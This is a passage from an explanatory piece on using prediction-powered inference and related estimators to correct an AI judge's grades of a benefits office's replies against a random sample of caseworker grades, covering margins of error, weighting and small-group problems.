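Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and Kawano and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to the difference estimator, an older method from survey sampling. The result is 88%, one point below the caseworkers' 89%, because the judge's scores were slightly higher on the sample than on the month as a whole. Publishing the judge's uncorrected 92% would have undercounted wrong replies by about 1,600.

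If enquiries had different chances of selection, each difference needs the same 1/πᵢ weight as in the Horvitz-Thompson estimate. With fᵢ for the judge's grade on enquiry i and yᵢ for the caseworkers' (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), the general form is:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ fᵢ + (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ) / πᵢ

The first sum covers all N enquiries and the second covers only the sampled ones.

The judge's grades make the estimate more precise if they usually match the caseworkers'. Suppose the judge passed 20 replies in the sample that the caseworkers failed, and failed four that they passed. The margin of error then depends on how much the differences vary:

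margin = 1.96 × √( (24/400 − 0.04²) / 400 ) = 2.4 percentage points

The caseworkers' grades alone would give a margin of 3.1 points. They would have to grade about 670 replies to bring it down to 2.4, so using the judge saves them from grading about 270. But if the judge and the caseworkers had disagreed on 60 replies instead of 24, with the same four-point gap, the margin would be 3.8 points, wider than with no judge.

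A tuned version of the method protects against a poor judge by giving its grades only as much weight, λ, as they deserve:

estimate = people's rate on sample + λ × (judge's rate on all − judge's rate on sample)

The office finds λ with a regression that measures how well the judge's grades predict the caseworkers'. λ is about 0.8 for the better judge here, which gives an estimate of 88.2%, and about 0.1 for the worse one, which gives 88.9%. With a useless judge, λ falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the 89% from the caseworkers' grades alone.

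Neither version works without a random sample. Suppose the office used its file of complaints as the sample, and caseworkers passed 33% of those replies while the judge passed 60%. The correction would be −27 points and the estimate 65%. That estimate would be unreliable because the judge's errors on complaints are weak evidence of its errors on other replies. The 400 cases must also be new to the judge. If the office had trained the judge on them, the judge would make fewer mistakes on those cases than on the rest of the month's replies, and the correction would be too small.

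The caseworkers' grades must also be accurate, because the method estimates how they would have graded all 40,000 replies. If they wrongly pass 5% of replies because they are using the old leaflet, the estimate will be about five points too high, however many replies the judge grades. The sampled cases therefore need the same independent first answers, adjudication and decision records as any other test case.

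Small groups remain a problem because a random sample of 400 contains only about eight hardship cases for correcting the judge. Kawano and colleagues also propose pulling each group's estimate towards the pattern in the other groups, and pulling harder where there are fewer human grades. This made the estimates more accurate overall in their two datasets, but it could still mislead the benefits office. Suppose caseworkers pass five of the eight hardship replies, or 62.5%, while the pattern in the other groups predicts about 90%. If groups typically differ from the pattern by ten points, the method gives the hardship cases' own result only about a quarter of the weight, and the estimate is 83%. The office would do better to draw 100 hardship cases and have caseworkers grade them all.
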